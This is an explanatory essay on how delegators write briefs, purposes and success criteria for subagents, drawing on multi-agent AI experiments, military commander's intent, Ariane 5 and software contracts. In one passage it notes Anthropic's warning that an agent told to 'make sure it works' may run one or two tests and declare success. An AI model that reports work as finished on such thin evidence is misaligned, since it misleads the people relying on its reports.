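Several agents did better than a single agent at every ledger length. They also reached the correct final balance more often, in 64% of ledgers against 49% at 20 transactions, 18% against 4% at 50, and 10% against none at 100. Some of the single agent's failures came from running out of its token allowance, but several agents still did better on ledgers where neither system ran out. Anchan and Sen chose this prediction method after the runs were complete, so its accuracy is less impressive than if they had chosen it beforehand.

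The experiments did not test the crossover itself. It was predicted at 10 transactions, with a plausible range from 6 to 27, and the shortest ledger had 20. Runs on ledgers of five or eight transactions could show whether a single agent does better on short tasks, which is the half of the theory that supports keeping a problem whole.

The test also favored the notes, because whoever wrote the instructions knew that an agent would never need an amount from more than twelve transactions back, except for an open hold, and could tell every agent exactly what to pass on. On a problem where nobody knows in advance which facts will matter, as in Byrnes's example of the meeting, h could be far larger than 0.036, and the crossover would then come later or never. It would also come later for a model that handles long records better, because λ would be lower. We can't infer from one small model's results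 where the crossover lies for the strongest current models.

### Forgetting the instructions with everything in view

In an earlier pilot with the same model, Anchan and Sen measured only the effect of a long context. The model solved 100 arithmetic word problems twice each, with a different amount of irrelevant prose before the problem each time. Each prompt began with an instruction to finish with a line giving the answer in a fixed form.

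| Tokens in view | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

The arithmetic was about as accurate at 63,000 tokens as at 107. But at 63,000 the model left out the answer line, one of the acceptance criteria, in 51 of 200 replies. The number was right in 47 of those, but a program looking for the answer line would have rejected all 51.

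No one had summarised anything, and the instruction was in the context the whole time, so an ideal reader would have lost nothing. An agent can therefore have sufficient context in the formal sense and still lose part of the intent because it was stated much earlier in the context.

Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would prevent most of these failures, but they did not test this. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, ran a similar experiment with three somewhat older models. The models followed formatting instructions 86% to 89% of the time when each came with a single writing task, but 67% to 72% of the time when the prompt also contained five arithmetic problems. With the same number of problems, they complied 93% to 100% of the time when the prompt put the instruction at the top, labelled it as important, and ended with a reminder to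 follow it.

Some of this improvement may have come from giving the models less to do, since the prompt with the reminder left out the original writing task. But the pattern of failures does suggest forgetting. Compliance barely fell for rules that apply throughout a reply, such as a ban on certain words. It fell most for instructions about the end of the reply, and one model's success in finishing with a required phrase dropped by 50 percentage points, though Mittal had only six prompts of each type. The clinic's request to compare B with A is an instruction of this second kind, since the answerer can follow it only after finding the figures for both.

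Following an instruction can also make the work itself worse. On single arithmetic problems, the three models were 3 to 11 points less accurate when they also had to follow a format, even with the reminder. A delegator therefore has a reason to restate only the criteria that matter for each part.

These results weaken the argument against splitting for a reason unrelated to the length of briefs. An agent that works alone on a long task may also need the intent repeated, and without a reminder it may return correct work that the delegator can't use. A subanswerer with a short brief has the purpose and criteria right beside the subquestion and little else in its context. Premise 3 counts every statement of the intent to a subanswerer as extra work created by splitting, but for AI agents some of that repetition would be worthwhile even without splitting. A fair comparison would also count the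 single agent's reminders.

The same applies to a fork. It has to work with the parent's whole conversation from its first step, and the user's original request could be 60,000 tokens back. The parent may see no need to explain anything because the fork already has all the same facts, but a sentence restating what the answer is for would add almost nothing to the fork's context.

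## Short statements of purpose

According to premise 2, a subanswerer must understand most of the problem before she can answer her part well. The most direct reply is that someone who already understands the problem can often say in a few sentences what matters for one part. Armies have relied on such statements since the nineteenth century, and developers of AI systems now have to work out what to put in them.

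### Only what would change the answer

The person with the dizziness question has to decide which patients to look at, which symptom to count, over what period, and what to compare B with. Suppose each decision has four options. Then there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to answer, and specifying one takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits. The pharmacist learned far more than 8 bits about her patients in five hours, but most of it doesn't affect which of the 256 is best. A clinic in another city, with different patients, prices and staff, might need the same figure, in which case both clinics could send the same brief.

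A brief therefore doesn't have to describe the problem. It only has to steer the reader away from answers that the clinic couldn't use. This one has 43 words:

> How often do frail people over 75 nearly faint on standing, in their first month on B and later, compared with A? Give margins of error. We want to prevent falls among patients living alone. Most take water tablets. Mention other fall risks.

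| Phrase | Wrong answer it rules out |
|---|---|
| "frail people over 75" | "6%", from a trial of mostly healthy people in their fifties |
| "nearly faint on standing" | A count of everyone who ticked "dizziness" on a form |
| "in their first month on B and later" | A rate for the whole year that hides a bad first month |
| "compared with A" | An alarming rate for B when A is just as bad |
| "Give margins of error" | A precise-looking figure from a study of 30 people |
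| "prevent falls among patients living alone" | "No suitable data exist", when records of broken hips would do |
| "Most take water tablets" | A figure from a study that excluded people who take them |
| "Mention other fall risks" | Silence about a warning that B weakens the bones |

The brief takes 11 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. It leaves out the prices, the budget and how well either drug works. The margins of error let the pharmacist judge for herself, once the other answers arrive, whether the figure is precise enough. She therefore doesn't need to say in advance how precise it must be, which she couldn't do without knowing how well B works. That difficulty had seemed to support premise 2.

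The sentence about falls also covers situations the pharmacist hasn't thought of. Without it, she would have to write 20 instructions if the researcher might find 20 things that each call for a different response. A researcher who knows the aim is to prevent falls can work out most of those responses herself.

The brief is short partly because its reader knows medicine and understands things from the word "frail" that a bookkeeper would have to look up. It is also short because the pharmacist singled out the water tablets from many facts about her patients, which is much harder to do before someone has made the mistake than after. Shortening the brief removes most of the reading, but the delegator still has to understand the problem and judge what matters.

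### A finding that the brief doesn't settle

Suppose the researcher finds that people on B fall less often than people on A but bleed more when they do, because B thins the blood. The brief is about falls, so B looks like the better drug. But the clinic worries about falls because someone may lie injured at home for hours, and for that person the bleeding could matter more than a slightly lower chance of falling. The instruction "Mention other fall risks" doesn't help, since bleeding doesn't make a fall more likely.

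"We want to prevent serious injuries" would have been a better statement of purpose. But then the researcher might find that B is safe for patients who start on half a dose, which requires an extra visit from a nurse. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many nurses the clinic has. However many sentences the delegator adds, a new finding can still raise a question they don't answer.

Often this does little harm, because the researcher can add a line reporting what she found and let the pharmacist decide. It does a lot of harm if she doesn't see that the finding matters, or has to act on it before anyone can reply. Soldiers often have to act before anyone can reply, so military orders are the longest-running test of short statements of purpose.

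### Commander's intent

Along with a unit's tasks, a military order usually includes a statement of what the operation is meant to achieve, called the commander's intent. According to the US Army's 1993 manual, it should make clear to subordinates what would count as success, so that they can still work towards it after the plan has broken down. Officers learn to include the purpose, the method, and the end state (how things should stand afterwards). Field Marshal Slim, a British commander in the Second World War, said that this was the one paragraph of his orders he always wrote himself. The statements are short, and in a collection of 97, most had between 76 and 200 words and the longest had 484.

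Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether short statements of purpose work. Four US Army battalion commanders each wrote an order for a defensive battle, including a statement of intent. Each gave his order to four company commanders, who used it to write their own orders and briefed him on them. Shattuck and Woods then invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond. Each company commander then thought aloud on video about what he would do, and the battalion commander watched and judged whether the response matched his intent.

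There were 32 such episodes, and the battalion commanders saw a match in 17. Shattuck and Woods discounted six of these. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the right action by luck. In the other three, his decision was quite different from the one his superior had described, but the superior accepted it because he was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches in 32, or 34%.

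The statements probably weren't too short to be useful, despite this result, because the investigators had designed both surprises so that the intent statement contained enough to guide a response. The company commanders who matched usually worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, then referred to the statement of intent. Those who didn't match generally never mentioned it. Some of them kept to their assigned task even when nearby events threatened the whole battalion's aim, and a few refused to act without more information. We can't be sure that using the statement caused the better decisions, since better officers may read their orders more carefully. There was also no group with a longer statement, or with none, to compare the 34% with.

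Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, raises a different objection in *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009). The battalion commanders judged whether a response matched the one they had in mind, though other responses might also have achieved what they wanted. The three decisions "along the right lines" may have been good ones. Counting them would raise the rate to 44%, and some of the 15 outright mismatches might also have been acceptable. The clinic has the same interest in results. If the pharmacist expects a fainting rate but receives a good comparison of broken hips, she still has what she needs.

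### When the statement describes a route

Shattuck and Woods thought that many statements failed because they described the method in too much detail. A detailed method describes only one way to reach the goal, so it doesn't help when something makes that way impossible. They recommend describing the range of acceptable outcomes and letting subordinates decide how to achieve one. Subordinates often need this freedom because plans rarely work exactly as written. In earlier research that they cite, on people working with an expert system, the correct way of solving a problem departed from the planned procedure in 78% of cases.

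A brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center was proud of a long statement he had written, most of which told each unit where to go and what to destroy. At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's task. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, replied that if the battalion didn't get this right, another task force wouldn't be able to get through. His reply explained the purpose of the task, which a page of phase lines and hill numbers had not made clear.

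Other American commanders wrote in much the same way. Stewart describes a study by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues of 35 statements from training exercises. All but one included the desired outcome, but only eight included the higher-level goals that the operation served. More than a third of the text described the plan, which the order already set out elsewhere. The exercises had no real division or corps above the brigade, so the commanders may have had few higher goals to pass on. But in *Commander's Intent* (Dotterer), an Army captain reports that company commanders also gave lengthy guidance under the heading of intent, and he blames this for poor results. This is his impression from watching exercises, and nobody measured how much the length contributed.

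A pharmacist at the clinic who wants to be thorough might show the same habit by writing "search the main trial databases, take studies from the last ten years, extract the dizziness rates and average them". These instructions are longer than "we want to prevent falls" and would not help the researcher if none of the studies were about frail people.

### The part that goes without saying

Stewart also discusses why a commander can be brief. The defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann compare intent to an iceberg. The stated part is the tip, and the much larger part below the water is the expectations that officers share from their training, profession and culture. An officer who reads "secure the crossing" knows, without being told, not to shell the village beside it.

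Sceptics could take this as support for premise 2, since the short statement works only because its reader has already learned a great deal. Stewart warns that armies must invest considerable time and resources before they can command this way. A general he quotes said that using the method with people who don't really understand it is likely to produce chaos, which is why coalitions tend to fall back on detailed orders.

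But an officer learns these things once and uses them for every order afterwards, so most of that knowledge doesn't count towards the overlap share of any one problem. AI models also have a lot of general knowledge that a brief doesn't need to repeat. That doesn't include what is peculiar to the clinic, and experience of working together may be a poor substitute for stating it. The company commanders in the experiment had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the longer-serving ones showed no clear advantage. With only 16 company commanders, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

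### What developers tell their subagents

When Anthropic was building its research system, the lead agent at first gave instructions that were too short, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded, in a passage that Willison quotes, that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries. Its published prompt for the lead agent, in *anthropic cookbook research agent prompts*, also requires every brief to contain relevant background, key questions, suggested starting points and guidelines on source quality.

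A brief can meet the simpler standard in fewer than 60 words, as one in UT Austin's *orchestration patterns* does. The subagent must find out why a PDF schedule is out of date and return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. The brief names the tools to use, forbids editing, and requires the subagent to stop after one testable cause or 12 minutes.

Nearly all of this is acceptance criteria and limits. It doesn't explain what the PDF is for, and the subagent probably doesn't need to know, because the cause of the stale file is the same whoever wants it fixed. But the criteria have to be concrete. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that an agent asked to "make sure it works" may run one or two tests and declare success, and recommends telling it to run all the tests and report every failure.

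Research questions usually depend more on their purpose. In *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the main agent wrote each brief as if to a new collaborator. The agent had to explain why the subtask mattered to the overall question, what the investigation had established, what was still uncertain, and which directions it had already ruled out. *SearchSwarm* reports that subagents given only a simple instruction tended to search aimlessly or look up facts the main agent had already confirmed.

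A model trained on records of this kind of delegation scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. Before that training, it scored 43.4 without delegating. The training, the delegation and the fuller briefs all changed together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from explaining the purpose.

A few words are also enough to tell an agent what is already finished. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studies coding agents that take over interrupted tasks and classifies 181 points at which one agent replaced another. At 61 of them, the task was already solved, and the new agent only had to avoid breaking the solution. A note such as "This works, leave it alone" could save such an agent all of its effort.

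*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test. On 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that require tools, subagents received the instruction alone, the instruction with context selected by the main agent, or the instruction with the full context. The selected context gave the highest score, but each question is worth two percentage points, so a narrow lead wouldn't mean much. The instruction already stated the objective and the criteria for success, so the experiment varied the background facts and held most of the intent fixed. The result supports sending less than the full context, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding a sentence of purpose.

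### The case for sharing everything

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took the opposite view in 2025. In a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents", its co-founder Walden Yan proposed two principles, which *Context Engineering* (2025) reproduces. The first is that agents should share their full records, not just individual messages. The second is that every action carries implicit decisions, which lead to bad results when they conflict. According to *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), a full record includes the files an agent examined, the questions it asked and the answers it received.

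In Yan's example, as told in *Cognition / Devin*, subagents build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and another builds a bird that doesn't match it. Sending both the user's original request wouldn't fix this, because neither can see what the other has chosen.

The example is a good argument against relying on statements of intent alone, but the subagents were missing a shared style, not the intent. The clinic's mix-up between ordinary and slow-release tablets is the same kind of problem. When both subagents start at once, they also have no full record to share, since neither has made its choices yet. They would have to work one after the other, which gives up the time that splitting the task was supposed to save. Alternatively, the delegator could settle the style first and add a sentence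 or a picture showing it to both briefs.

Yan gives another reason to doubt summaries. Developers used to have a large model describe a code change and a small model carry it out, and the small model often got it wrong because the description was slightly ambiguous. *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes this passage and his more general point that people are efficient at telling each other what matters most, but that doing so "takes nontrivial intelligence". If he is right, the reply to premise 2 depends on how capable the delegator is, and gets stronger as models improve.

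Cognition's practice has moved in that direction. In April 2026, it announced that the landscape had changed and that Devin now used a few specific multi-agent arrangements (Cognition, 2026). It still recommends sharing as much context as possible, according to ZenML's *multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, and has only one agent write code. But sharing more context adds reading. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, splitting stopped reducing the amount of reading once the brief passed 40% of the full record.

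Even a capable delegator can drop a detail that the subanswerer needs word for word. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build working AI agents, includes a system whose main agent delegates the coding to a subagent. The finished program must use the exact field names in a contract file. In some failures, the main agent knew a field's name but never included it in any message to the subagent, which the benchmark calls a hand-off loss. An agent that does its own coding avoids this loss because it reads the contract file directly. A summary of the contract's purpose wouldn't help the subagent, since a program that expects one field name will reject a synonym. But instead of copying out the contract, the delegator can tell the subagent where the file is.

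### Looking things up

That suggests a different way to keep briefs short, by sending little and letting the subanswerer fetch the rest. Ought built this into Mosaic, its software for splitting questions, using pointers, which are short labels that stand for longer texts. An answerer can open a pointer or pass it on unopened, so a question about a hundred-page document can move down the tree without everyone reading the document.

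Suppose the clinic's records run to 40,000 tokens in 20 sections, and the brief lists the sections by title. A subanswerer who opens two of them reads about 4,000 tokens instead of 40,000, and the saving grows with the size of the records. The pharmacist no longer has to guess which sections matter, but she does have to give the sections informative titles. The researcher who finds that a study excluded people on water tablets will probably open a section called "Other medicines our patients take" but not one called "Appendix C".

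Looking things up helps only if someone has written them down. The records may list every patient's tablets but not how the clinic weighs a fall against an extra nurse's visit.

### Asking back

The subanswerer can ask about anything the delegator didn't write down. The delegator then doesn't have to address questions that never come up, but she has to take time to answer those that do. If eight subanswerers each ask three questions and each answer takes five minutes, the pharmacist spends two hours answering, more than the 96 minutes she would spend writing eight briefs at 12 minutes each. People also differ in how many questions they want to be asked. Yan says in TBPN Digest's *cognitions walden yan on building devin* (2025) that some users find Devin needy because it asks too many questions before starting, while others would like it to check in more often.

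Questions also tend to come at bad times. Shattuck and Woods note that when something unexpected happens, the people on the scene are busiest when their superior most needs information from them. This is less of a problem for machines. Cognition lets a managing Devin send context or corrections to sessions it has started while they are still running, so a delegator that notices an omission can fix it without starting again.

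The more serious weakness is that a subanswerer asks only about what she knows she is missing. The person who sent back "6%" could have asked questions but had no reason to, because the six-word brief looked complete, the trial had a clear figure, and nothing suggested that the clinic's patients were unusual. *AppSci-Bench* also has a category for this, the elicitation gap, in which the main agent never obtained information because it never asked for it. Agents that did all the work themselves had the same problem. They failed to follow the contract in only two programs, and in both they had never asked what fields the response needed.

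A delegator can also be unaware of what it doesn't know. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared models that searched for information themselves with models that delegated. Delegating did not consistently improve accuracy. When the question depended on events after the delegating model's training had ended, delegating could lower accuracy substantially, while the same model did much better using the tools directly. One possible explanation is that a model with outdated information writes a brief based on it, and the subanswerer then faithfully answers the wrong question. A model that searches for itself has a chance to notice that something has changed.

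A statement of purpose helps the subanswerer notice when she has something to ask about. Someone who knows only the criteria has no reason to mention that B thins the blood. If she also knows that the clinic is worried about people lying hurt at home, she is much more likely to see that the bleeding matters and to ask how the clinic would weigh it. A delegator can also say when to come back. In *RobotUse* (2026), which applies delegation to robots, a subagent receives a subgoal, its constraints and the relevant context. It returns when it has finished or when it finds that the subgoal or constraints need rethinking, and its report includes the reason and any unresolved issues. "Come back if the answer turns on something we haven't mentioned" would add 11 words to the clinic's brief.

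None of this helps when a subanswerer has misunderstood the purpose but feels sure of it. For that case, Shattuck and Woods suggest that the delegator ask the questions, describing a hypothetical situation and checking how the subordinate would respond. The pharmacist might ask, "What would you send me if the only good study was of people in their fifties?" If the answer is "that study's figure", she has found the misunderstanding in under a minute, before the researcher has done any work based on it. She can only test situations she can imagine, but a wrong reply to one of them often indicates how the researcher would handle the rest.

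## Success criteria passed down from the original question

The delegator has to write a separate statement of purpose for each subquestion, even if it is short. Acceptance criteria may take less work, because the original question usually comes with some, which she can copy into every brief or narrow for each part. She can also rely on standards that all her subanswerers share through training or a document they have all read.

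### Copying the criteria unchanged

Suppose the clinic's board wants a recommendation that names a source for every figure, fits on two pages, and has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. The pharmacist copies all three conditions into five briefs. The rule about sources works, since a report names a source for every figure exactly when each of its parts does. The page limit doesn't, because five two-page answers make ten pages. The error limit fails too, because if each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 41% chance that at least one is wrong.

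Copying criteria from an earlier project can also fail in a less obvious way, because the new project may not need them. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after its ignition sequence began. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), its guidance unit was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4. On Ariane 4, the program that aligned the unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that a countdown interrupted in its last seconds could restart quickly. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept the requirement so that the two rockets would have the same software.

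Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a number that had always stayed small on Ariane 4 grew too large for its 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The inertial reference unit shut down, as its specification required for any such error, and its backup had just done the same. The main computer then treated the unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit.

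The supplier had followed its specification, and the unit had passed tests harsher than the conditions expected in flight. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. Engineers also left the real unit out of their simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered it fully qualified on its own.

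*The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, a case study, disputes the Board's emphasis on software and attributes the failure to the engineering of the system as a whole. In *Put it in the contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argued that the program should have come with a statement of its assumptions.

### An error budget for the clinic

The pharmacist can replace the 10% limit with a stricter one for each part. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. If each of the five answers has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 10%. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. If she knew they were independent, she could relax the limit for each part only to 2.1%.

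Splitting the allowed chance of error equally among the questions does not always take the least work. Suppose that halving an answer's chance of error doubles the work, and that the dizziness question takes nine times as much work as each of the others to reach the same reliability. The split that takes the least work then allows a 4.3% chance of error on dizziness and 1.4% on each of the others, and it takes a quarter less work than allowing 2% on every question. But the pharmacist can choose this split only if she knows roughly how hard each question is.

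She also needs to know how the answers combine. The 2% limit assumes that one wrong answer can ruin the recommendation. If it takes two, the limit is looser:

| What makes the recommendation wrong | Limit for each answer, whatever the pattern of errors | Limit if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| One or more wrong answers | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Two or more wrong answers | 4.0% | 11.2% |

To find out which row applies, she has to work out how the recommendation depends on its parts, which is work on the whole problem. She can skip this and ask for 2%, which is safe in every case in the table. But if 11.2% would have been enough, the subanswerers will do more than five times the necessary work.

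When an answer is a number, she also has to decide how far off it can be before it counts as wrong. Suppose the clinic considers one hospital stay caused by the illness as bad as three falls, and wants the total harm, counted in falls, to be accurate to within 12 per 1,000 patients. An error of 6 falls and an error of 2 hospital stays together use up that margin, because 6 + 3 × 2 = 12. So the person estimating hospital stays has to be three times as precise as the person estimating falls. Working this out requires knowing how the clinic weighs the two, but the subanswerer only needs to be told "within 2 per 1,000".

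Deriving criteria therefore requires understanding the whole problem, as premise 2 suggests, but the subanswerers don't have to repeat that work. At the clinic, the pharmacist has already done most of it. In Ought's tree of assistants, nobody has, and a 10% error budget divided among 10,100 assistants allows each only about one error in 100,000 answers. People aren't that reliable, so a tree of this size would have to check or repeat answers to tolerate individual mistakes.

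### Contracts between parts

Software designers formalize derived criteria by describing each component with a contract (A, G), where A is what the component may assume about everything around it and G is what it guarantees as long as A holds. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they check each component against its contract. If the contracts fit together, these checks are enough to show that the whole system works.

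*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) proves exactly when such contracts fit together, for systems whose overall goal is a list of requirements on individual parts. Any part that meets its own requirement must also satisfy what its neighbours assume about it, and assumptions that could be false must not form a circle.

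The clinic could create such a circle by accident. Suppose it buys only ordinary tablets of B. One subanswerer agrees to price ordinary tablets if the other finds the dizziness figure for them, and the other agrees to find that figure if the first prices ordinary tablets. If both use the slow-release version instead, neither has broken the agreement, because neither condition was met. The pharmacist can prevent this by telling one of them to use ordinary tablets whatever the other does.

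Designers can also calculate a missing criterion from the ones they have. Hoare and He (1987), in *The weakest prespecification*, did this for programs that run in two stages. Given the goal of the whole program and a description of the second stage, they derived the least demanding condition on the first stage that still achieves the goal. For contracts, this operation is called the quotient. *Pacti* (2023) uses it to find what a missing component must do, given the specification of the system and of the part that already exists. If the system's contract is (A, G) and the existing part's is (A′, G′), the formula in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) amounts to this for the missing part:

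Assumption: A, and if A′ then G′

Guarantee: A′ and G

The missing part can assume that the existing part works as guaranteed, but it must provide whatever the existing part needs and achieve the overall goal.

For example, the clinic might have a spreadsheet that converts a rate of near-fainting into an expected number of falls, but only for monthly rates in people over 75. The answer about dizziness then has to be a monthly rate for that age group. The pharmacist can take this criterion from the spreadsheet without thinking again about how her patients live, but only because someone wrote down which inputs it works for.

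It is less clear how much work contracts save. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) hoped the method would make large verification problems easier, but found that success depended critically on constructing suitable simplified descriptions of the parts. Finding the right assumptions was also difficult manual work until researchers automated it. The system in *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) starts with a rough assumption and corrects it whenever it finds a counterexample.

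*Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) used automatic methods like these to test whether dividing a system helps with verification. The researchers tried every way of splitting each test system in two. They could verify a larger system by checking the halves than by checking the whole in only a few cases, and then it was only a few sizes larger. This result favours the sceptics, because splitting rarely helped even with automation, though splits into more than two parts might have gained more.

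Some methods avoid circular agreements by designing all the contracts and controllers together. This requires solving one large problem covering every part, and solving it again whenever the division changes. Kanno and colleagues instead let each part build its contract from local information. Each part must then be ready for anything its neighbours might do, and finer divisions require more caution. The pharmacist makes the same trade when she asks for 2% instead of working out how the answers combine.

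### Tests that AI planners write

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule for AI agents that they call "contract-first decomposition". The rule is part of a framework, not an experimental result. It lets an agent delegate a task only if the result can be checked precisely. If checking would be too subjective, costly or complex, the agent splits the task further until each piece can be checked with an available method, such as an automated software test.

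*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar idea with a system named VeriMAP. GPT-4.1 reads the whole task, splits it, and writes tests for each part. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, does each part without seeing the whole task and tries again if its answer fails a test. If it keeps failing, GPT-4.1 makes a new plan. The table compares VeriMAP with two simpler ways of splitting the task and with GPT-4.1 working alone. In one of the simpler versions, a checker judges each answer only against the instruction for that part.

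| | School maths | Competition maths | Hard programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, no checks | 57.2% | 21.4% | 28.4% |
| Split, instruction as the criterion | 87.0% | 29.0% | 28.4% |
| Split, derived tests (VeriMAP) | 93.6% | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 91.8% | 40.8% | 36.5% |

With derived tests, the smaller model did about as well as GPT-4.1 alone. The smaller model had scored only 25.0% on competition maths when working by itself. The tests may not explain all of the improvement, because VeriMAP also passed answers between parts in a fixed format with named items, which the simpler versions did not.

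Planning, which included writing the success criteria, cost less than either doing the work or checking it. The criteria averaged between 140 and 382 characters. But the tasks were short, and planning would have cost more if the planner had first had to read a clinic's records.

Derived criteria helped less when the planner couldn't express them as code. On questions about news articles, nearly all the tests were written in prose for a model to judge. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, derived tests scored 78.2% and the plain instruction 77.6%. With two other planners, derived tests scored 10 and 14 points lower than the plain instruction. Most of the clinic's criteria would also be in prose.

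Passing the tests was also weak evidence that the final answer was right. On competition maths, 58.8% of the answers were wrong, and VeriMAP's tests passed nearly all of them. On hard programming tasks, the tests passed a wrong program in 23% of cases, compared with 72% when the instruction was the criterion, but they also rejected a correct program in 22% of cases.

One of the maths problems shows why a good test may need information from another part. The smaller model looked for values that made a denominator zero and found two, but one was wrong because a common factor cancelled. A checker with access only to that step accepted both. VeriMAP's planner had given a later test the equation from an earlier step, and that test exposed the error.

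Criteria for neighbouring parts can also look fine individually but not fit together. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested this with Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that code meets its contracts. They removed the contracts from working programs of two to five functions and had models write new ones. Even with eight attempts per program, the best model succeeded on 2% of programs in which each function feeds the next. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had succeeded more than 58% of the time. Xu, Li and colleagues observed that if one function promised slightly less than the next needed, the proof could fail all along the chain.

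*From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that a full set of contracts is about as long as the code itself, and can be longer for a simple function that evaluates a quadratic. In such cases, the criteria add substantially to the length of the brief.

The models in these tests, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 verification tasks from real software systems. Those tasks are different, but the result suggests that current models would do much better than 2%.

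### Criteria that do not divide

Some criteria apply only to the answers taken together. Suppose one subanswerer correctly finds from a study of full doses that B works well, and another correctly finds from a study of half doses that B rarely makes people dizzy. There may be no dose at which B is both effective and safe. The recommendation can still be wrong when every answer meets its 2% limit, because the error budget rests on the assumption that five right answers will produce a right recommendation.

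If the pharmacist foresees this, she can write "at full dose" in both briefs. Each subanswerer can then meet the condition alone, but neither will discover that a half dose would have been better. Writing "at the same dose, whichever it is" would let them use a half dose, but neither could check that the doses match without seeing the other's work.

The right way to divide the total length depends on the findings. An even split of two pages among five answers gives each 0.4 pages, but if B turns out to cause serious bleeding, that may need a whole page, while the price needs only one line. Emphasis is even harder to divide. Each subanswerer may reasonably put a warning at the top of her answer, and the board then receives five warnings with no sign that only one matters.

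No part can show that the delegator asked the right question, either. The clinic might get five excellent answers about moving patients from A to B when it should have considered a lower dose of A. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) similarly points out that a program can pass every check against a specification too weak to capture what its author intended. Splitting the task further, as contract-first decomposition requires, wouldn't help, because the smaller pieces would inherit the mistake.

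Someone therefore has to read the answers together. This adds to the time the delegator spends combining them, but only once, rather than once per subanswerer. Reading five half-page answers for conflicting doses or misplaced emphasis might take ten minutes. Deciding whether the clinic asked the right question could take much longer, since it means going back to the original problem.

### Standards that every subanswerer shares

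Training or a standing document can give subanswerers common standards before any question arrives. William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, discussed this in 2019 as part of an argument about HCH. One can picture HCH as work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. A worker called Bob sees a single question, thinks about it briefly, asks other workers subquestions, and returns an answer. The hope is that the whole system will be safe because Bob means well and reasons as people do. Saunders thought this picture was incomplete because it leaves out the people who design how Bob should work.

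He described two alternatives. In one, a research team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions, with the subquestions to ask for each and simple code to combine the answers. A computer then looks up what to do, so Bob isn't needed. In the other, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split up questions while keeping the system open to human correction. Bob studies the manual carefully, and the team monitors his work. Bob takes the place of a table too large to write down, just as a trained translator can take the place of a list that pairs every ten-word English sentence with its German translation.

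Saunders was concerned with safety, but a manual also spreads the time spent explaining over many questions, as an officer's training does. If Bob spends 20 hours learning the manual and then answers 1,000 questions, the learning adds 72 seconds to each. Teaching it to five people for the clinic's question alone would take 100 hours of their time.

General standards can catch some mistakes even when nobody has explained the purpose. If the manual requires every answer to describe the people studied, an answer of "6%" becomes "6%, among mostly healthy people in their fifties", and the pharmacist can see that it is the wrong figure. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted a similar rule, that every mission-critical device come with a declaration of its limits. Someone who knew Ariane 5's trajectory could then have compared it with the guidance unit's limits, even if the supplier had never seen the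 trajectory.

But Bob can't learn from a manual what a particular question is for. If he had the wrong figure, he would find out only after doing the work, when he followed the rule about describing the people studied, and he would have to start again.

One commenter objected that Saunders's alternatives give up part of what made HCH attractive. People who reason for themselves may notice problems that nobody foresaw, while a table or manual covers only the problems its writers foresaw. Saunders partly agreed. Someone following a manual can still understand a question with a typo, which a table might fail on, but people who see only a little of the problem have little chance to notice anything else.

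AI models get many of their shared standards from training. Tomašev and colleagues worry that models with these standards question too little, because they will carry out almost any request that doesn't break a firm rule. A small misunderstanding of the intent can then pass down a chain of agents that delegate to one another. They want agents to recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous and to challenge it or ask a person.

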